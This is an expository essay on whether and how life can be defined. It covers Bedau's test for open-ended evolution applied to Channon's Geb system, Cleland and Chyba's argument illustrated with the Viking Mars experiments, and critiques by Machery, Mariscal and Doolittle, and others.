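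In a typical run of six million steps, there were more than 580 million births. Diversity remained bounded because Channon had limited the number of agents and the size of their networks. But new activity stayed positive, and mean activity kept rising much faster than in the shadow. Bedau and colleagues had noted that total activity could also grow without limit in this way, though they had never seen it happen, so Channon counted the result as a version of class 3. Three of his 20 runs did not fit the pattern. In two, the population nearly went extinct, and in the third, the only species stopped reproducing.

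Channon then looked for faults in the test. When diversity is bounded, a single component that never disappears can make the mean grow forever. If there are 50 components, it raises the mean by a fiftieth of a unit at every step. He thought the median would be a better measure, and Geb's median activity appeared bounded after he adjusted for the shadow. He did not trust this result either, because the shadow and the real population become less alike over time. He concluded that the test could not yet show whether Geb's evolution was unbounded.

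By 2006 Channon had revised the test. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, he reset the shadow every 1,000 steps to match the real population. A component gained activity only if it survived in the real run but not in the shadow. Five of the 20 new runs went extinct or stagnated, but in the typical run the adjusted median grew without limit and new activity stayed positive. Channon concluded that there was reason to believe Geb's evolution was unbounded, but that certainty would require testing more systems.

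This is the strongest result for an artificial system on Bedau's test, but it is hard to say what Geb's agents had evolved to do. Channon could follow their behaviour in the early stages. The first successful species turned in circles while trying to mate and kill, and some rivals evolved to turn towards its members and attack. Later agents' networks were too complicated to interpret. The statistics show that new growth rules kept appearing and lasting, but not whether the agents were behaving in new ways.

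In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Bedau, Packard, Channon and other artificial life researchers concluded that biological evolution was still more open-ended than any artificial system. They also cited Channon's finding that the complexity of Geb's most complex agents grew only logarithmically with the size of the world and the limit on neurons. Multiplying both by ten would therefore add the same amount of complexity whether they started small or large.

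A more basic difficulty is that researchers have to choose the components before they can count them. Bedau and colleagues recognised in 1998 that their statistics would not directly register an entirely new kind of component. If they had tracked only single-celled organisms, for example, they could have detected the origin of animals only through its effects on those organisms. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) adds that components can acquire new functions without being replaced, which the statistics also miss.

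Researchers still use Bedau's approach. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) calls the 1998 classification the best available test, although few people use it. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of evolving patterns in a simulated world, uses a later version in which a component gains activity only while its share of the population is growing.

But researchers disagree about what the test should detect. López-Díaz and colleagues explain that some researchers think a steady supply of novelty is enough for open-ended evolution, while others also require complexity to grow. Packard and colleagues describe a workshop in York whose participants concluded that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution and no single test for them. Bedau had hoped to use supple adaptation to explain life, but researchers now have competing definitions of that process too.

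### Mules, corpses, stable ecosystems and economies

Bedau considered several apparent counterexamples to his theory, including the sterile mule. A sterile mule contributes nothing to the adaptation of its lineage, but it exists only because of fertile animals that do, so it is alive in the secondary sense.

A corpse is a harder case, because the same evolving population produced both the corpse and the animal it used to be. Bedau answered that a complete version of the second clause would include further conditions for organisms, presumably including metabolism. This gives the right result, but it makes metabolism the difference between a living mule and a dead one. A supporter of metabolic definitions could reasonably ask what the mule's evolutionary history adds.

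Some ecosystems seem to reach a stable state in which adaptation stops, yet their plants and animals are plainly alive. Bedau replied that supple adaptation produced these ecosystems and that their stable periods are temporary. He treated this as an empirical claim and accepted that his theory would be false if it were wrong. But the reply has the strange implication that whether organisms are alive during a pause in adaptation depends on whether adaptation later resumes. If an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth during a long pause, no new adaptations would follow, so the pause would not be part of a history of supple adaptation and the organisms living then would not count as alive. Bedau could say that they were alive because of how their ancestors evolved, but then it would not matter whether the pause was temporary.

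Other cases seem to show supple adaptation without life. Populations of clay crystals might evolve by natural selection, and economies constantly adjust to circumstances nobody foresaw. Because of such cases, Bedau and Packard proposed in 1992 that supple adaptation was only a necessary condition for a system to contain life. By 1996 Bedau had changed his mind and argued that if these systems really do adapt supplely, they deserve to be called living. He added that people already speak of an economy's vitality.

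The economy may even do better on Bedau's test than most artificial life programs. In 1998 Bedau and colleagues suggested that the economy might belong in class 3, and Packard and colleagues describe a later study of patents that found that new clusters of technology kept appearing. On Bedau's view, a market could be alive even though Tierra's population did not show the growing adaptation seen in the biosphere.

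### Explanation instead of intuition

Bedau could accept calling an economy alive because he did not think a theory of life had to match ordinary judgements. Physicists try to explain matter rather than our concept of matter, and Bedau thought theorists should likewise explain life rather than our concept of life. He proposed judging a theory by how well it explains the hallmarks of life and answers certain puzzles, such as whether life comes in degrees and how it is related to mind. A critic would therefore need a better explanation, not just one odd case, to replace his theory.

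Under this standard, imagined counterexamples matter much less. Boden had imagined species that never evolve. Bedau agreed that such species were conceivable but bet that none exists anywhere in the universe. Benner defended NASA's definition in much the same way.

But Bedau still relied on ordinary judgements to decide what needed explaining, because Mayr compiled his hallmarks from organisms that everyone already considered alive. An economy has few of these hallmarks, since it has no distinctive molecules and no genetic program. If economies are alive, many of the hallmarks are not general features of life, and explaining them is weaker evidence for a general theory of life.

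A process can also explain living things without being alive itself, just as erosion explains the shape of canyons without being a canyon. Bedau called supple adaptation itself alive because it unifies the phenomena of life, but a common cause can unify its effects without being one of them. Someone could agree that supple adaptation produced every organism on Earth and still say that only the organisms are alive.

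The second clause has a more practical problem, because Bedau never specified what it means to explain something "in the right way". He didn't want to count cars, spiders' webs and beavers' dams as alive, although all of them exist because of living things. But the economy creates cars and keeps them running, much as the biosphere creates and sustains organisms. If the economy is a living system, Bedau would need a further condition to exclude cars, and metabolism is the obvious candidate.

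Bedau acknowledged this gap, saying he was setting the stage for a definition that others would complete, and he left the wording unchanged when he reprinted the paper in a 2010 anthology. The gap matters most for the borderline cases that made people want a definition. If chemists assembled a cell from purified ingredients and it began to feed and repair itself, it would be a product of human design, like a car. Whether it was alive would depend entirely on what "the right way" means, at least until its descendants began to adapt.

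## The argument that a definition must wait for a theory

Bedau left part of his definition for others to complete. In 2002 the philosopher Carol Cleland and the planetary scientist Christopher Chyba argued that nobody could yet complete any definition of life, because biologists had no general theory of living systems.

The argument of Cleland and Chyba has five steps:

1. A definition gives the meaning of a word by analysing a concept people already have.
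2. This works for categories that exist only because of human interests, such as bachelors. Nobody could discover that some bachelors are married.
3. It does not work for natural kinds. Nature settles what belongs to them, so people's concept of a natural kind may be incomplete or wrong, and they need a scientific theory to find out what the kind is.
4. Nobody has a general theory of life, and all known life is a single example.
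5. So if life is a natural kind, people who define it now can only list the features by which they recognise it, and they will go on disagreeing about which features are essential.

The argument is based on an analogy with water. Before chemists had a molecular theory, someone defining water could only say that it was wet, odourless, tasteless and good for quenching thirst. Different people would have chosen different properties, and some other liquid might have had all of them. Wording the list more carefully would not have led anyone to H2O. Molecular theory let chemists identify ice and steam as water too, and explain why sea water behaves differently from stream water.

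A thing can also show the usual signs of a kind without belonging to it. In the seventeenth century people debated whether bats were birds, because bats looked more like birds than like rodents. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

Cleland and Chyba do not claim to know that life is a natural kind. If it is not, they say, its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice. But in comparing life with water, they treat it as a kind that science could discover, so the obstacle to defining it is ignorance, which research could remove. Their conclusion that the controversy is "inescapable" for now depends on treating life this way. If life were not a natural kind, researchers could end the controversy at any time by agreeing on a convention, as astronomers did when they reclassified Pluto. The planetary scientist Bruce Jakosky suggests something similar in the University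 of Colorado Boulder's *Can we define 'life'?*, where he compares viruses to Pluto and proposes letting scientific consensus decide whether a thing has most or all of the characteristics of life.

In *What Is Life*, McKay (2004) objected that life is like fire rather than water, because it is a process and not a pure substance. But most of the argument still holds, because nobody could say correctly what fire was until chemists understood combustion. Before then, people explained fire by phlogiston, an invisible substance they thought burning things gave off.

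In 2002, Cleland and Chyba hoped that a theory might one day supply a statement about life as precise as "water is H2O". In *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term 'life'* (2022), Cleland denies that even "water is H2O" is a definition, because a single H2O molecule has no temperature or pressure and the purest water also contains ions. On this version of the argument, a theory of life would replace the search for a definition instead of completing it.

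### Theorising from one example

Biochemists have some evidence that life on Earth is not the only possible kind. They have made genomes with unfamiliar bases and proteins with unfamiliar amino acids, as Cleland (2022) points out in *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology*. Nobody knows how much more life's molecules could differ on a world like Saturn's moon Titan, which has lakes of liquid methane. Cleland concludes that we cannot safely generalise from our one example of life unless we have good reason to think it is representative.

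But a theory does not have to generalise from examples. Benner's argument that genetic molecules in water need a repeating charge relies on general chemistry, and it could be right even if nobody ever found a second form of life. Cleland could answer that life on Earth is our only reason to expect genetic molecules at all.

The philosopher Kelly Smith gave a more hopeful comparison in *Life Is Hard* (International Journal of Astrobiology, 2016). Until the 1990s, planetary scientists knew of only one system of planets around an ordinary star, yet they developed useful general ideas about planets. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks theorising from a single example is pointless. It also gives Cleland some support, because many of the first planets found around other stars were giants in very tight orbits, which few astronomers had expected from studying our own system.

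### What the Viking landers found

Cleland's main example of how definitions can mislead a search is the Viking mission, which put two landers on Mars in 1976. According to Drake's *Has NASA already found life on Mars?*, they are still the only landers sent to another world to look for living organisms. Each carried three biology experiments, all of which tested soil for signs of metabolism.

| Experiment | Procedure | Expected sign of life | Result |
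|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Exchange | Wet the soil, then add nutrients | A change in the gases above the soil | A burst of oxygen, even from heated soil |
| Labeled Release | Add nutrients containing radioactive carbon | Radioactive gas | Radioactive gas, but none from heated soil |
| Pyrolytic Release | Expose the soil to radioactive carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide | Radioactive carbon in organic matter | At most a weak signal |

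The Gas Exchange result was fairly easy to dismiss. McKay explains that the oxygen appeared too quickly for microbes to be a likely source, and that it still appeared after heating that should have killed them.

The Labeled Release result was harder to explain away. The lander injected soil with a weak solution of seven nutrients. *Clays and the Origin of Life* lists all seven as products of the Miller–Urey experiment, which had made organic molecules without life. Microbes that fed on the nutrients would give off radioactive carbon dioxide. In tests on Earth, the method had detected as few as about ten bacteria per millilitre. The Martian soil gave off plenty of radioactive gas, but soil that the lander had first heated to 160°C for three hours gave off none. Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat, who ran the experiment, had specified in advance that these results would be signs of life, and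 they concluded that they had found it.

Then the team gave the soil a second dose of nutrients. Living microbes should have produced more gas. Instead, no new gas formed and about 30 per cent of the earlier gas disappeared from the chamber. Nobody had anticipated this, and it was hard to explain with or without microbes.

For most scientists, a fourth instrument decided the matter. It heated soil and analysed the vapours, and it found no organic molecules even though it could detect a few parts per billion. Although NASA had not intended it as a test for life, Cleland and Chyba point out that it became one, based on a biochemical definition in which life requires organic molecules. Harold Klein, the head of the biology team, wrote in 1978 that without the other instruments' data, scientists would almost certainly have taken the Labeled Release result as evidence of biology. Klein and most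 of the team attributed the result to an oxidising chemical in the soil.

Later work weakened the evidence on both sides. The instrument that looked for organic molecules could have missed a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. In 2008 the Phoenix lander found perchlorate, a salt that destroys organic molecules when heated. *An organics-forward approach to searching for life on Mars* (2026) concludes that perchlorate probably kept Viking from detecting organic molecules, and reports that a reanalysis of the Viking data found traces of a likely by-product. But perchlorate also supports the chemical explanation. *The Oxygen Release Instrument* (2019) cites evidence that the products of irradiated perchlorate reproduce the main results of both the Gas Exchange and Labeled Release experiments.

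The dispute has lasted fifty years. David (2026), in *Did Viking 1 find life on Mars 50 years ago?*, quotes a claim that Viking "more likely than not" found microbes, at roughly 1,000 cells per gram. That concentration is far below what the fourth instrument could detect, so its failure to find organic molecules neither supports nor refutes the claim.

Cleland thinks both camps made the same mistake. Levin and Straat treated their criteria as a definition and announced that they had found life when the soil met those criteria. Most other scientists decided that the result was not life and then looked only for a chemical cause. Cleland thinks they should have investigated the biological and chemical explanations equally seriously. *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures* (2017) also attributes the inconclusive outcome to how the question was framed, since the mission looked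 for activity in organisms living in the soil at the time.

A general theory of life might not have helped much, though. Both camps would have agreed that microbes feeding in the soil were alive. They disagreed about whether lifeless soil could produce the same results, and they needed to know more about Martian chemistry to answer that.

### Tentative criteria

Cleland proposes searching instead for anomalies, things that do not fit what scientists currently believe about either living or non-living matter. Primordial Scoop's *The Problem with Agnostic Biosignatures* describes the approach. Researchers choose tentative criteria, which include features of all life on Earth, features of life in particular environments, and features that are rare in non-living things. Something that meets several criteria deserves closer study but is not necessarily alive, and researchers can revise the criteria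 as they learn more.

Research on a Martian meteorite is an example of how scientists can revise a criterion for life. Some bacteria on Earth make tiny, very pure crystals of magnetite, which they use as compasses. In 1996 researchers reported similar crystals in a meteorite from Mars and took them as part of the evidence for fossil microbes. Other scientists then made similar crystals without organisms, and most astrobiologists now reject the original interpretation. Even so, Cleland thinks the crystals were a promising anomaly when researchers found them. Scientists can keep magnetite as a criterion but look for features harder to produce without life, such as crystals arranged in chains.

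Another criterion, McKay's "Lego Principle", is that living things build their large molecules from a small set of parts. Proteins on Earth use 20 amino acids, almost always in their left-handed form, although nonbiological processes produce many others. A sample with large amounts of a few molecules but very little of their close chemical relatives would therefore suggest life, even if none of the molecules were familiar.

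The history of ribozymes shows why Cleland worries about overlooking anomalies. Thomas Cech's team found RNA cutting and rejoining itself in a preparation they thought contained no enzymes. Biologists then believed that only proteins could catalyse such reactions, so the team spent a long time trying to remove a protein that was not there. More than a year passed before they seriously considered that the RNA itself was the catalyst.

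Tentative criteria resemble the cluster accounts of life. Cleland says that something must meet "enough" of them, which again leaves open how many are enough and how much weight each should get. This matters less here because researchers use the criteria only to decide what to study next, and they can correct a bad choice later. But a lander can carry only a few instruments, so its designers must decide in advance which anomalies it will be able to detect, and they mostly have to base that decision on life on Earth.

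### Grading the evidence

Researchers who look for life now often grade their evidence instead of giving a yes or no. In 2021 James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed the seven-level Confidence of Life Detection scale. The first level is detecting a signal that life is known to produce. Researchers then rule out contamination, show that life could produce the signal in that environment, and rule out the known non-biological sources. The highest levels require independent evidence and follow-up observations.

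A scale like this does not need an agreed definition of life. Jan Spacek (2022), in *Why the term 'life' is useless in astrobiology*, notes that a related white paper on standards of evidence deliberately left the word undefined. Scientists can also report a discovery without overstating it. NASA, for example, describes findings by its Perseverance rover as "potential biosignatures", or clues that suggest ancient microbial life.

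The main criticism is that researchers can rule out only the non-biological explanations they have thought of. In 1976 the Viking scientists suspected an oxidant, but they did not know about perchlorate. Cleland, by contrast, worries that if the scale's first level requires a signal already associated with life, an unfamiliar organism may never reach it, and scientists may mistake the organism for a poorly understood chemical process. Stricter tests reduce false alarms but make strange forms of life easier to miss.

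### Do intuitive counterexamples matter?

Cleland and Chyba support their case with counterexamples, such as fire and mules, to earlier definitions. They add that anyone who dismisses a counterexample as unimportant must be relying on a criterion that the definition leaves out.

Smith replied that a counterexample drawn from intuition does not refute a scientific definition. Scientists often overrule ordinary judgements when they have a better way to classify things. Cleland and Chyba's own example of bats supports this, since zoologists classed bats as mammals despite their resemblance to birds. Smith also argued that biologists need not require a definition to give necessary and sufficient conditions, because philosophers disagree about whether a good definition must do so.

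The reply is correct about mature sciences, but zoologists had reasons from anatomy and physiology to overrule people who thought bats were birds. If a definition of life excludes mules, its supporters need a comparable reason to overrule common opinion. Benner offered one by treating the NASA definition as part of a theory about which kinds of life are possible. Smith's point therefore applies to a definition only to the extent that a good theory supports it, which is close to what Cleland and Chyba said.

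*Is defining life pointless?* (Bich and Green, 2016) makes a more modest case for definitions, arguing that operational definitions can guide research even if nobody agrees on necessary and sufficient conditions. Quanta Magazine reports that other philosophers considered this a cop-out. Cleland and Chyba object that operational definitions do not explain anything. Litmus paper, for example, identifies acids without showing what acidity is. This is true, but litmus paper is still useful to a chemist who only needs to separate acids from other liquids.

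### Should scientists drop the word?

Spacek (2021), who works on the search for life, drew a more radical conclusion from the lack of a definition. *Null hypothesis* compared life to phlogiston and suggested that biologists drop the word, as psychologists had dropped "soul". If astronomers discovered intelligent machines heading for Earth, the discovery would still matter even if the machines could no longer evolve and so failed a definition of life. Spacek wanted researchers to say exactly what they were looking for, such as replicators, metabolism or unexplored chemistry.

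Cleland answered in 2022 that phlogiston was a hypothesis, which chemists invented to explain burning and abandoned when it failed. "Life", like "water", names things people can observe and want to explain. Spacek then asked what "life" explained that "chemistry" and "evolution" did not. In a second essay, Cleland replied that this has the explanation backwards, because life is the thing to be explained, as water is in chemistry. If scientists replaced "life" with terms from the biochemistry of Earth, they might also fail to recognise life with a different biochemistry.

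Spacek's machines show that researchers don't need to call something alive to find it worth studying. Cleland's warning applies less to broad replacements such as "unexplored chemistry" than to narrow ones such as "DNA". But broad terms can be ambiguous. Boden found three senses of "metabolism", so scientists who switched to that word would still have to say which they meant.

Spacek and Cleland met in Florida in 2024 and argued for a couple of days. According to *Spacek vs. Cleland* (Spacek, 2024), they still disagreed about the word "life", but both advised astrobiologists to look for anomalies. Spacek wants researchers to describe what they find and leave philosophers to argue about whether it is life. Cleland expects that enough examples will eventually lead to a theory of life.

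### Choosing the examples

Spacek raised a difficulty with Cleland's plan in a comment on her first essay. If researchers found complex, evolving chemistry that did not need water, how would they know whether it was a second example of life or only interesting chemistry? Under the plan, scientists collect examples of life before they have a theory, but they seem to need a definition to choose the examples.

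The history of water and jade suggests that biologists need only a rough idea of life to begin studying it, not necessary and sufficient conditions. People collected samples of jade by their appearance, and mineralogists later found that the samples were of two kinds. In the same way, biologists could start with whatever resembles known life and remove some examples later if a theory gave them reason to.

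This works best when people mostly agree on the first samples. People agree that elephants and oak trees are alive, but those all belong to the one example of life we already have. The new examples would be the cases people dispute. A theorist who counts Tierra's programs among the samples will look for something they share with bacteria and will not conclude that life must be chemical, while a theorist who leaves them out may well reach that conclusion. The choice of samples could therefore exclude artificial life as effectively as the word "chemical" does in the NASA definition.

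## Arguments that life is not a natural kind

Cleland's plan to collect examples of life until a theory emerges depends on living things sharing something that a theory could describe. Samples of water have something in common, but samples of jade turned out to be two different minerals. Some critics of definitions suspect that life is more like jade, or that it is not a category at all. If they are right, biologists will not find the definition that Cleland and Chyba once hoped for.

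### Three separate claims

Critics often conflate three claims: that life has no single essence, that the concept is useless to science, and that living things do not really differ from non-living ones.

The philosopher Robert Pennock called life a cluster concept and denies that it has a single essence. Schoenmakers (2023), in *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life*, explains that Pennock drew on Darwin, who saw no definite line between a species and a variety. Pennock concluded that several definitions of life can be acceptable at once, each shaped partly by the facts and partly by what a researcher wants to know.

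Knuuttila and Loettgers (2017), in *What are definitions of life good for?*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing life with gold. Every gold atom has 79 protons. Biological species have no such fixed property, because their members vary and evolve, and biologists use several concepts of species for different purposes. Knuuttila and Loettgers think that life is even more complicated and so even less likely to have an essence. But a category can stay the same while its members change. Every lineage has changed enormously since the Cambrian period, yet all of them still metabolise and evolve.

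The philosopher Elliott Sober doubted that the general question "What is life?" has an interesting answer. Suppose engineers built a machine that took in energy, grew, repaired itself and reproduced. Biologists could study how it did each of these things, and Sober thought this would leave little to ask about whether it was "really" alive. Some scientists also find the question unhelpful. Schoenmakers cites the biologist Jack Szostak, who tries to build simple cells and has not seen definitions help explain how chemistry became biology. The ecologist Rob Hengeveld never needed a definition of life to study ground beetles, and pointed out that nobody needs a definition of the Moon to explain its origin. This comparison is not quite fair, because the Moon is a single object that astronomers can point to, whereas researchers studying the origin of life must decide which stage of a long chemical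 history to explain.

The science journalist Ferris Jabr denied the distinction between living and non-living things in a 2013 essay for Scientific American. Jabr argued that all matter consists of arrangements of particles, which range in complexity from a hydrogen atom to a brain. People have picked a point on this range and called everything beyond it alive, but in Jabr's view the division exists only in their minds. The philosopher Jiri Benovsky argued that "is alive", unlike "is round", does not name a genuine property, because it is vague and no test settles what is alive.

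Both accept that a cat differs from a stone in many ways, but they deny that being alive is a further difference on top of these. However, a distinction can be real even when the change from one side to the other is gradual. Noon is different from midnight, even though day turns into night without any exact moment of change. Benovsky himself counts being able to play the violin as a genuine property, and that is vague too, since a beginner can sort of play.

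None of the three claims follows from the others. Weeds have no common essence, but farmers find the word useful and people can easily tell a weed from a rock. Even if life is a natural kind, Hengeveld could study beetles without knowing what defines life.

### Life as one historical individual

The philosopher Carlos Mariscal and the biologist Ford Doolittle think the search for an essence of life is mistaken from the outset, because it treats life on Earth as one example of a kind. They propose that "Life" is the name of a single thing, the lineage made up of the last universal common ancestor of all known organisms and all of its descendants.

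They modelled this on a view of species that the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull defended in the 1970s. On that view, a species is an individual, a single thing spread out over time, rather than a class whose members share a nature. It has a beginning, usually an end, and organisms as its parts. An animal on another planet that looked exactly like a tiger would not be a tiger, because it would not share tigers' ancestry. If Life is an individual in this sense, it is no surprise that nobody can find its essence, because organisms belong to it by descent and need not have an essence in common.

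Ancestry settles some of the usual test cases. A mule is part of Life, while a flame and a crystal are not. A virus is part of Life if its lineage began with genes that escaped from cells, but not if it began independently, so deciding its status requires historical evidence. Tierra's programs descend from one that Ray wrote, so they are not part of Life whatever they do. Microbes on Mars would be part of Life if their ancestors had come from Earth in a meteorite, but not if they had a separate origin, even if they were almost identical to bacteria.

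Mariscal and Doolittle still allow people to use "life", with a small l, for things that resemble parts of Life. But they hold that which resemblances matter is a question of interest and preference, not of fact. One astrobiologist may look for metabolism and another for evolution, and both searches can be worthwhile, but there is no point in arguing over whether the results count as life. Similarly, a Tierran program resembles organisms in copying itself and evolving, but it has no chemical metabolism. Once people know this, there is nothing more to discover about whether it is alive, so strong artificial life is neither a true nor a false claim about the world.

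The proposal has the odd consequence of excluding the common ancestor's parents from Life, along with the cells that lived alongside it and whose descendants all died out. These cells presumably fed, grew and divided, but they do not descend from the common ancestor. Mariscal and Doolittle could start the lineage earlier, with the first living cell, but they would need a definition of life to identify that cell. Ancestry also cannot distinguish a living mule from a dead one, which was a problem for the evolutionary definitions too.

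A more general objection is that an individual can also belong to a kind. The Sun is an individual with its own history, and it is also a star. Showing that life on Earth is a single lineage therefore does not show that it belongs to no kind. Mariscal and Doolittle could reply that astronomers have a theory of stars and billions of other examples, whereas biologists have no theory of life and no other examples of it. That is true, but it is Cleland's point about present ignorance, and it gives no reason to think that the choice of resemblances will always be a matter of preference.

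### Machery's dilemma

Machery begins with how people argue about definitions of life. Someone proposes that living things evolve, and a critic answers that mules do not. This is an objection only if both share a concept of life that includes mules. They cannot share a scientific concept, because that is what they disagree about, so Machery infers that they rely on the folk concept. Yet many of the same people say they are looking for a scientific definition. Boden, for example, held that scientific findings could overrule common sense about what is alive, but also appealed to common sense when criticising other definitions. Machery thinks they have to choose between the two concepts, and that neither leads to a useful definition.

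Most psychologists have given up the general idea that people sort things using definitions in their heads, an idea that attempts to define the folk concept of life may rely on. If people understood "murder" through a definition such as "intentional killing", they should take longer to process "murder" than "kill", but experiments found no difference. People also classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones, which a definition would not explain, because a robin and a penguin meet the definition of a bird equally well. A few concepts, such as "bachelor" and "prime number", do seem to be definitions, but people can state those definitions when asked, which they cannot do for life.

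A definition might still match people's judgements even if they do not use it to make them. Machery thinks this is unlikely on any of the main psychological theories of concepts. These theories variously hold that people

- compare a thing with a typical member of the category
- compare it with particular members they remember
- ask which category would best explain its features
- draw on stored perceptions
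- do some combination of these.

In Machery's view, none of these methods requires a thing to have any particular property for people to count it as alive. A philosopher could discard awkward judgements until the rest fitted a definition, but there would be many ways to do this, each leading to a different definition, and no obvious way to choose between them.

Machery accepts that scientists may be able to define a scientific concept of life instead, and that their definition need not always match common opinion. But he thinks too many disciplines are involved, and he expects their definitions to cover different things. Synthetic biologists can test in the laboratory whether something evolves, but a lander's mission on another planet is too short for that test. Astrobiologists look for the molecules of cells as clues, while artificial life researchers ignore molecules because they care about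 what a system does. People who study life's origin need a definition loose enough to include very simple systems. Artificial life researchers should prefer a strict one, because a program that met only a loose definition would not be impressive.

He considers several ways to choose between them. Scientists could adopt whichever definition is closest to the folk concept, but the definitions will probably disagree about unclear cases, where the folk concept gives no guidance. They could count something as alive only if it meets every discipline's definition, or if it meets at least one. Either rule would be another definition, stricter or looser than the rest, and scientists would have to explain why it was better.

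Machery concedes that disagreements about how to define life within a single discipline may be resolved as the discipline progresses, because its researchers are using the same theoretical tools to explain the same phenomena. He sees no hope of resolving disagreements between disciplines this way. He concludes that defining life is either impossible or pointless, and suspects that the projects that seemed to need a definition could proceed without one.

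### What ordinary people mean by "life"

When Machery wrote, almost nobody had studied how adults think about life, so he had to rely on research about concepts in general. Beisbart and Reuter later ran four online studies of this, reported in *What Is the Folk Concept of Life?* The first was the survey in which 102 people named growth more often than any other feature.

| Study | Participants analysed | Task | Main result |
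|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | Name up to three features of living things | Growth, breathing, reproduction and nutrition were the most common answers |
| 2 | 56 of 127 | Estimate what percentage of species have each of ten features | About two-thirds answered 100 per cent for cells and for organic matter |
| 3 | 64 of 129 | Rate how surprising a species without each feature would be | Cells and organic matter scored highest, followed by reproduction |
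| 4 | 264 of 523 | Judge whether something that lacks one feature is a living being | Most people did not treat any of the three features tested as necessary |

Few people in the first study mentioned cells. But in the second, more people thought that all species consist of cells than thought that all species reproduce or grow. The third study was meant to measure how central a feature is, or how much other features depend on it. A species without cells surprised people more than a species that does not grow, as would be expected if they think that growth and reproduction depend on cells.

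In the last study, each participant read that scientists had found, or had produced, an entity with only two of these three features: being made of cells, reproducing, and taking up nutrition. On average, participants agreed that something could be a living being without reproducing or without taking up nutrition. They were divided about an entity without cells. About 52 per cent agreed that it was a living being, 36 per cent disagreed, and the rest were neutral.

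These results support Machery's prediction that the folk concept would not supply a set of necessary conditions. But Beisbart and Reuter propose that ordinary people think of life as a natural kind. On their account, people recognise living things by obvious features such as growth, believe that living things also share some deeper nature, and expect scientists to discover what it is. People tend to think this nature has to do with cells or organic matter, but would change their minds if scientists found otherwise. This would explain why the features people think of first are not the ones they consider universal.

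If this is right, Machery's argument about the folk concept shows only that people cannot produce a definition of life by consulting their own concept. They could not define water that way either, but there was still something for chemists to find. Machery could say that looking for life's hidden nature is part of the scientific project, which he treats separately. But then researchers do not have to choose between the folk and scientific concepts at the outset, because they can begin with the folk concept and let science correct it, as Cleland recommends.

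However, the evidence for this reading is not very strong. In the last three studies, Beisbart and Reuter kept only participants who said that at least 90 per cent of species are made of atoms and that no more than 10 per cent can do complex mathematics, which excluded about half of them. These control questions were meant to remove people who had misunderstood the task or whose view of life was far from the scientific one. But people with unscientific views are part of the public, and leaving them out makes the folk concept look more scientific than it is. With everyone included, only 52 per cent thought that all species consist of cells, though the average surprise ratings for cells and organic matter changed little.

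Surprise may also be a poor measure of what people think is essential. Someone who learned at school that all organisms have cells would be surprised by an exception, whether or not they thought cells were essential to life. The last study would also have been hard to use against the natural-kind account. If participants had insisted that living things must have cells, cells would have been the essence they believed in. Since most did not insist, Beisbart and Reuter say that participants are open to new discoveries. The two acknowledge that their data do not fully rule out a cluster concept.

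In the full sample of the last study, people were less inclined to call an entity a living being if scientists had produced it rather than found it. The difference was between 0.5 and 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, depending on which feature was missing. If this pattern is reliable, people would be less inclined to call an artificial organism a living being than a natural one with the same abilities.

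### Do different disciplines need different definitions?

In his argument about scientific concepts, Machery assumes that disciplines with different aims will define life differently. But many of his examples concern what researchers can conveniently test, not what they think life is. Doctors may diagnose an infection from a blood test and pathologists from a culture, without disagreeing about what the infection is. Similarly, Benner accepts an evolutionary definition of life but would have a lander look for molecules with a repeating charge.

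Machery's point about artificial life has a similar weakness. Researchers who want to convince sceptics have a reason to aim for a strict definition, but this does not show that the definition is correct, or that a biologist who has no sceptics to convince should reject it.

The existing definitions also don't line up well with disciplines. Ray worked on artificial life and Joyce on the origin of life, but both made evolution central to their definitions. Boden, like Ray, wrote about artificial life, but she thought metabolism was essential and that no program could be alive. If the different aims of disciplines were the main cause of disagreement, Ray's definition should be closer to Boden's than to Joyce's.

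Machery concedes that a single discipline might agree on a definition of life, but this may be too generous. Artificial life researchers share many programs and tools, yet they have no agreed test even for open-ended evolution. Shared tools may not be enough to produce agreement. This matters for agency too, because people in several disciplines are trying to define it.

Machery's argument also depends on whether life is a natural kind. Chemists, physiologists and oceanographers study water for different reasons, but they all accept that it is H2O. If life had a similar underlying nature, disciplines with different aims could all discover it. Machery replies that nature rarely offers only one useful way of classifying things, so it is unclear whether living things form a single kind. This is a reasonable doubt, but he does not show that life in particular lacks a common nature. He therefore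 gives those who think it has one, as Bedau did, little reason to expect that the disciplines will never agree.

### Definitions as research tools

Defining life may still have a point even if each discipline ends up with its own definition. Machery has some sympathy with the idea that each discipline should use its own, but says that this means giving up on finding out which definition is right. Several philosophers reply that finding the one right definition was never the main purpose of defining life.

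Bich and Green, who defended operational definitions, argue that scientists usually develop a definition for a particular kind of experiment. Schoenmakers explains that such a definition combines necessary conditions with "satisficing" ones, which are enough for the purpose at hand.

Knuuttila and Loettgers agree that definitions are useful but think operational ones are not sufficient, since much research on life happens outside the laboratory. They describe three other types. One is the theoretical definition, which develops one main idea about life, such as autonomy for Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues or collaboration for Dupré and O'Malley. Knuuttila and Loettgers think these two definitions could be partly complementary even though the two differ on viruses, because scientists often use conflicting models of the same thing.

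Transdisciplinary definitions, such as NASA's and the biochemist Daniel Koshland's list of seven "pillars" of life, help people from different fields talk to each other. Koshland's pillars include an organised program, a supply of energy, and the ability to keep chemical reactions from interfering with one another. The terms in these definitions are vague, and Knuuttila and Loettgers consider this an advantage. One scientist can take "self-sustaining" to mean metabolism and another can include reproduction, yet both can work on the same general problem. Knuuttila and Loettgers compare such terms with "electron", which the physicists J. J. Thomson and Richard Feynman both used while ascribing different properties to electrons.

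However, because the NASA definition is vague, whether Lincoln and Joyce's RNA enzymes fit it may depend on whose reading of "self-sustaining" one accepts. A shared phrase may have helped the NASA panel plan its research, but it was not precise enough to determine whether a particular experiment had produced life. Thomson and Feynman were in a better position, because physicists could use experiments to correct what either of them said about electrons.

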